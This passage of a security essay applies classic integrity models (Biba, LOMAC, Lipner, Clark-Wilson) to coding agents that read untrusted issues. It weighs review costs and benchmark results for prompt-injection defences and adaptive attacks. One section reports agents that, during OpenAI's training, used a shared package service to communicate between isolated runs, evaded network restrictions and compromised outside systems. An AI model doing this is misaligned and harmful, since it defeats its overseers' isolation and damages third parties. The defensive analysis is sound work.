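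Rules are also easier to tighten than detectors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps every earlier restriction in force. If the example project adds Makefiles to its protected files, the gate will still refuse the tainted edit to uv.lock. A team that retrains a detector to catch a new attack has to check that the detector still catches the old ones.

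Most projects also already rank their sources. Maintainers trust merged code more than a comment, let only a few people push to the main branch, and review a newcomer's patch more carefully than a colleague's. GitHub's scale from "merged" to "none" makes that ranking explicit. People are more likely to tolerate a rule that rarely surprises them, and an experiment with Linux offers some support for this.

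### Label creep and the experience of LOMAC

On a public project, most agent tasks begin with outside text, and under the low-water-mark rule one untrusted document taints the whole session. Suppose each document the agent reads has a chance r of being untrusted, independently of the others. After k documents, the chance that the session is still clean is

(1 − r)ᵏ.

If each document has a 5% chance of being untrusted (r = 5%), the chance that a session is still untainted is about 60% after 10 documents and 8% after 50. These figures assume that documents are independent, but one web search can return many strangers' pages at once. Still, a long session will usually end up tainted even if a maintainer began it, and the label creep described earlier sets in.

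In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) tried the low-water-mark rule on ordinary Linux computers. LOMAC had two levels. System programs and configuration files were high, while users' files and everything from the network were low. The rule applied even to programs with administrator privileges.

Fraser wanted users not to notice LOMAC, so he based its boundary roughly on the one Linux already had between the administrator's files and everyone else's. The evidence that this worked is thin but encouraging. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of the laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it. The scientist, who was using the machine only lightly, found out only when Fraser brought it up 11 days later. Compiling the Linux kernel also took only 3.1% longer with LOMAC.

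But some programs had good reasons to mix levels. The system logger has to copy messages from low programs into a high log file, and administrators need to change high files over a network that LOMAC treats as low. Fraser put such programs on a short list that LOMAC never demoted. If an attacker took over one of them while it ran at the high level, LOMAC would not stop the damage.

Like the logging program, a coding agent brings untrusted text into a protected place. Maintainers who tire of holds will be tempted to exempt the agent in the same way, which would remove the protection where the project needs it.

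LOMAC's file upgrader is a better precedent. This small program, called lup, let an administrator move a low file, such as a downloaded update, into the high area. It kept a log and could upgrade files only if the administrator started it at the high level. But it didn't require the administrator to inspect the file first, and a merge button doesn't require inspection either.

An early version of LOMAC had three levels and protected more files. Fraser dropped this design from later versions because users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels and choose the right one each time. A coding agent would similarly need one session for each stranger's issue and separate sessions for the maintainers' own tasks. People find this switching tiresome, but a project can automate it for agents, since starting a session takes little effort. Short sessions with one issue each are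 therefore the most practical response to label creep, although they don't help with tasks that depend on outside text.

Programs can also lose access halfway through a job. Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes programs that crash because, after reading a low-integrity file, they can no longer finish writing a high-integrity one. The researchers built a system that refuses to open the low-integrity file in such cases, so that the program fails early and can respond sensibly. APPA's choice between a lower label and a child branch serves the same purpose for agents.

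### Graded labels

Finer labels might also slow label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "soft" labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each input. If the agent fixed the README typo after opening issue 212, that edit might contain almost no information from the issue, while the parser fix would contain a lot. A maintainer could then review the most influenced changes first.

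Soft labels would be useful for ordering a review queue but risky for deciding which changes can skip review, because a few bits are enough to steer which file the agent edits, as with APPA's fixed answer formats. Soft labels would also be estimates, so the gate would lose its main advantage, predictability.

The paper suggests two other ways to get finer labels. Researchers could remove an input and see whether the agent's actions change, as some of the systems described earlier do. They could also trace the input's influence inside the model if its weights are open.

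### Origin and correctness

A label records where a change came from, not whether it is good. If a maintainer's careless instruction leads an agent to break the parser, the change is still labeled "approved", while a fix based on a stranger's correct diagnosis is labeled "none". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about signatures, which establish who wrote something but not whether it is safe or correct.

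The label shows only whether someone without authority over the project could have steered the change. This matters because an attacker can look for a flaw that the tests miss. Origin is also harder to fake than content. An attacker can reword an issue until it looks harmless, but to raise its starting integrity level, they would have to take over a trusted account or spend time earning trust. A project still has to check every change for correctness, but it can use the label to decide which ones deserve extra suspicion.

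### When people review every change anyway

A small project gains little from labels at the merge if its maintainer actually reads every line an agent writes with care, because every pull request gets a review with or without a label.

Few projects can be sure that a person reviews every change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, many pull requests had no human review. When reviewers are scarce, they can use the label to decide which changes to focus on, and when to read the issue behind a change as well as the diff. Review also comes too late for files that can take effect on an unmerged branch, such as Git hooks.

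### Routes that nobody labels

Labels protect a project only if they cover every route that data can take. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident that occurred during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation of agents, with some safeguards switched off. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents used a shared package service to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate and to get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a research cluster at OpenAI.

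In Biba's terms, the package service was a store without labels. A session at "none" could have left text there for a session at "approved" to read. Coding agents fetch packages constantly, so a project should either label what comes from such a service or stop agents from writing to it. According to the paper, the incident shows that the isolation was incomplete, not that controls outside the model are bound to fail. That seems right, but the paper also concedes that complete isolation is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

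### Lipner's separation of development and production

Lipner wanted rules for an ordinary business that writes its own software. Kantarcioglu, in *Integrity Policies*, lists five requirements:

1. Users run existing production programs and do not write their own.
2. Programmers develop and test on a separate system. If they need real data, they get a copy through a special process.
3. Installing a program on the production system also requires a special process.
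4. The business controls and audits that installation process.
5. Managers and auditors can see the state of the system and its logs.

To meet them, Lipner gave everyone and everything both a secrecy level and an integrity level. Young describes the full scheme in *Lipner's Model*, and the table shows the part that matters most for code. Each level pairs a class with a compartment, and "operational" is a higher integrity class than "low".

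| Who or what | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Application developer | low, development | low, development |
| Code in development | low, development | low, development |
| Software tools | low, no compartment | operational, development |
| Production code | low, production | operational, production |
| Ordinary user | low, production | low, production |

The permissions follow from the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules together. A developer can read and change code in development because the levels match. The developer can use a compiler, which has higher integrity, but cannot change it. Production code is in a different compartment, so the developer can neither read nor change it. An ordinary user can run production code but not alter it.

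Moving a finished program into production changes both of its labels, and as Young notes, neither set of rules has an obvious way to do that. Lipner therefore gave a few "system controllers" a special right to move programs into production.

In this scheme, a coding agent would be an application developer. It could edit src/parser.py, because that is code in development. The lock file and the workflow are more like software tools, because they determine how the project installs its packages and runs its tests. The agent could use them but not change them. This is close to the example project's gate, and it doesn't require tracking what the agent has read. But it would also block a package update the maintainer requested, and it would treat the typo fix and the parser fix identically.

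Lipner's secrecy compartments would also help with the workflow attack that adnanthekhan reported. If the project's publishing keys were in the production compartment, a workflow running at the development level could not read them, no matter what an agent had written into it.

The main practical difference is that Lipner checks code when it moves into production, while Biba's rules apply to every write. Under Lipner's approach, a project that publishes a new version once a month could do one thorough audit a month, but a project that deploys after every merge would gain nothing. Other developers and their agents would also be building on uncleared code until the audit.

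### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses' need for integrity. Their paper led to a meeting that October, and NIST's report on it, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, summarises their alternative as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

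The Clark-Wilson model divides data into two kinds instead of ranking it by integrity level. Constrained data must always be valid, while unconstrained data can be anything, such as what a customer types into a form. Only certified procedures may change constrained data, and each procedure must log what it does. The system keeps a list of triples, each specifying which user may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it, and only the certifier may change the list of people who can.

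Issue 212 and the agent's patch would both be unconstrained data, and the main branch would be constrained. A maintainer's triple might be

(maintainer, merge after review, main branch).

The agent would have a triple for opening a draft pull request but none for the main branch. It also could not edit CODEOWNERS, the file that names who must review which parts of a project, because that would amount to changing the list of triples.

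The hardest requirement is that a procedure accepting unconstrained data must, for every possible input, either produce valid constrained data or reject the input. A bank can certify a procedure that checks the account number and amount on a deposit form, but nobody can certify one that accepts every sound parser patch and rejects every unsound one. A project can certify only that certain steps happened, such as a second person approving this exact version and the tests passing. CXI's validators have the same limit.

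The table compares how the three models would handle a tainted patch at each stage.

| Stage | Biba | Lipner | Clark and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The session may write only at its own level or below | The agent may change development code but not the tools | The patch is unconstrained data |
| Review | Raises the label, by a decision outside Biba's rules | Part of the special process | Somebody other than the author approves it |
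| Build | The build drops to the level of the code it reads | Uses tools that developers cannot change | A certified procedure runs and logs its work |
| Release | Only code with a high enough label | A controller uses the special right | Only a certified procedure can change the release |

Modern practice is closest to Clark and Wilson's model, because protected branches, required approvals and signed build records all control how a change is made. Neither their model nor Lipner's includes a record of what the author had read. The author in those models was generally an employee whom the business could ask. A coding agent may have read a stranger's issue minutes earlier, and its account of what it read is unreliable. The best fit for software is probably a Clark-Wilson procedure for merging that uses Biba's label as one of its inputs.

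### What enforcement costs

People have to step in when a rule blocks an action, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measures cost by counting approvals. For one run τ of an agent, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls whose labels break the policy. The total number of approvals is then

Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completes.

The paper's other measure, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k. At k = 0 the agent works alone. The table shows results on the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini model, averaged over five runs. The first agent has no labels, so it has to ask before every consequential action.

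| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Session label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Measured this way, labels save work because they show which actions do not need human approval. The session label cut approvals by a third without reducing the number of tasks the agent could complete.

It is unclear how far this carries over to code. The count covers only completed tasks and assumes the person would approve every request. It also treats all approvals as equal, but approving a calendar entry takes seconds and reviewing a patch can take an hour. Prudentia needed no approvals on a second benchmark, which used simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, but the tasks there were to post a comment or upvote a post. The agent could do those without reading untrusted text, but it would have to read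 some to fix the bug in issue 212.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. In a repository, such an endorsement could start the kind of chain described earlier.

Biba-style rules can also leave work unfinished. CaMeL, a defence by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each value in it came from. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A seven-point drop seems modest given that protection. The comparison also puts CaMeL at a disadvantage, because it had to finish without human approvals,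 while the undefended agent could take any action.

The security figures warrant more caution. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had tested such defences mostly against fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences, which tried to detect malicious text or train models to ignore it, had also looked strong on fixed tests. When other researchers designed attacks specifically against twelve of these earlier defences, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

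Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. A language model writes the rules and can update them during the task, and a fixed program applies them. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran each task three times.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
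|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but this may be due more to the attack than to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues aimed it at the model that writes Progent's rules, and suspect that this made it less effective at steering the agent. They did not try automated optimisation or an attack that uses only permitted actions. The latter is more worrying for code, because a harmful parser patch requires only permission to edit the parser.

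The test also provides little evidence about integrity labels, because Progent does not track where data came from. Biba's rules would have applied at the point the adaptive attack targeted. A model that has read untrusted text should not be able to loosen the agent's rules, for the same reason that a tainted session should not edit its own settings.

In this setup, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The drop in completed tasks would probably be smaller with a stronger model.

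### Forty pull requests in one month

These benchmarks do not measure how much reviewing labels would require of a maintainer, so here is an invented month on the example project. Agents open 40 pull requests, 30 of which begin with outside issues. The other 10 begin with a maintainer's request, but in 4 of those the agent later reads outside text, such as a web page about a library. This 40% rate matches the earlier estimate for a session that reads 10 documents, each with a 5% chance of being untrusted.

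| What the session read | Documentation only | Source code and tests | Protected file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began with an outside issue | 6 | 19 | 5 | 30 |
| Began with a maintainer, then read outside text | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only trusted text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Under the strict rule, the agent never sees untrusted text. Under the session rule, the gate holds every pull request from a tainted session. The path-sensitive rule is the example project's decision table, which uses both the label and the files.

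| Rule | Human reviews | Refused | Merged without a hold | Never attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, no labels | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict, issues stay hidden | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Strict, maintainers endorse each issue | 30, of issues only | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Session | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Path-sensitive | 31 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The strict rule requires no reviews if the maintainers give up three-quarters of the work. If they endorse all 30 issues instead, they read 30 bug reports, which are probably shorter than the patches, and then merge 30 unread patches that strangers helped shape. A careful project would review those patches too, making 60 decisions in total, more than it would make without labels.

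The path-sensitive rule requires 31 reviews, 29 of tainted documentation and code and 2 of edits to protected files from clean sessions. That is only three fewer than the session rule requires, but the session rule would merge those two clean edits without review. The path-sensitive rule also rejects the five tainted edits to protected files, and a maintainer then has to redo whatever was worth keeping. Accepting tainted documentation that no agent or build reads would remove up to six more reviews. The risk is that people copy installation commands from it.

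The saving depends mostly on where the work comes from. Let n be the number of pull requests, p the share that begin with outside text, and q the chance that any other session reads some along the way. The session rule then requires

n(p + (1 − p)q)

reviews. For the example project, this is 40 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 34. A company team that starts only a tenth of its tasks from outside text would need about 18 reviews instead of 40. If that team also kept its sessions short enough to bring q down to 0.1, it would need about 8. The same discipline would take the public project only from 34 reviews to 31, because most of its work begins with somebody else's bug report.
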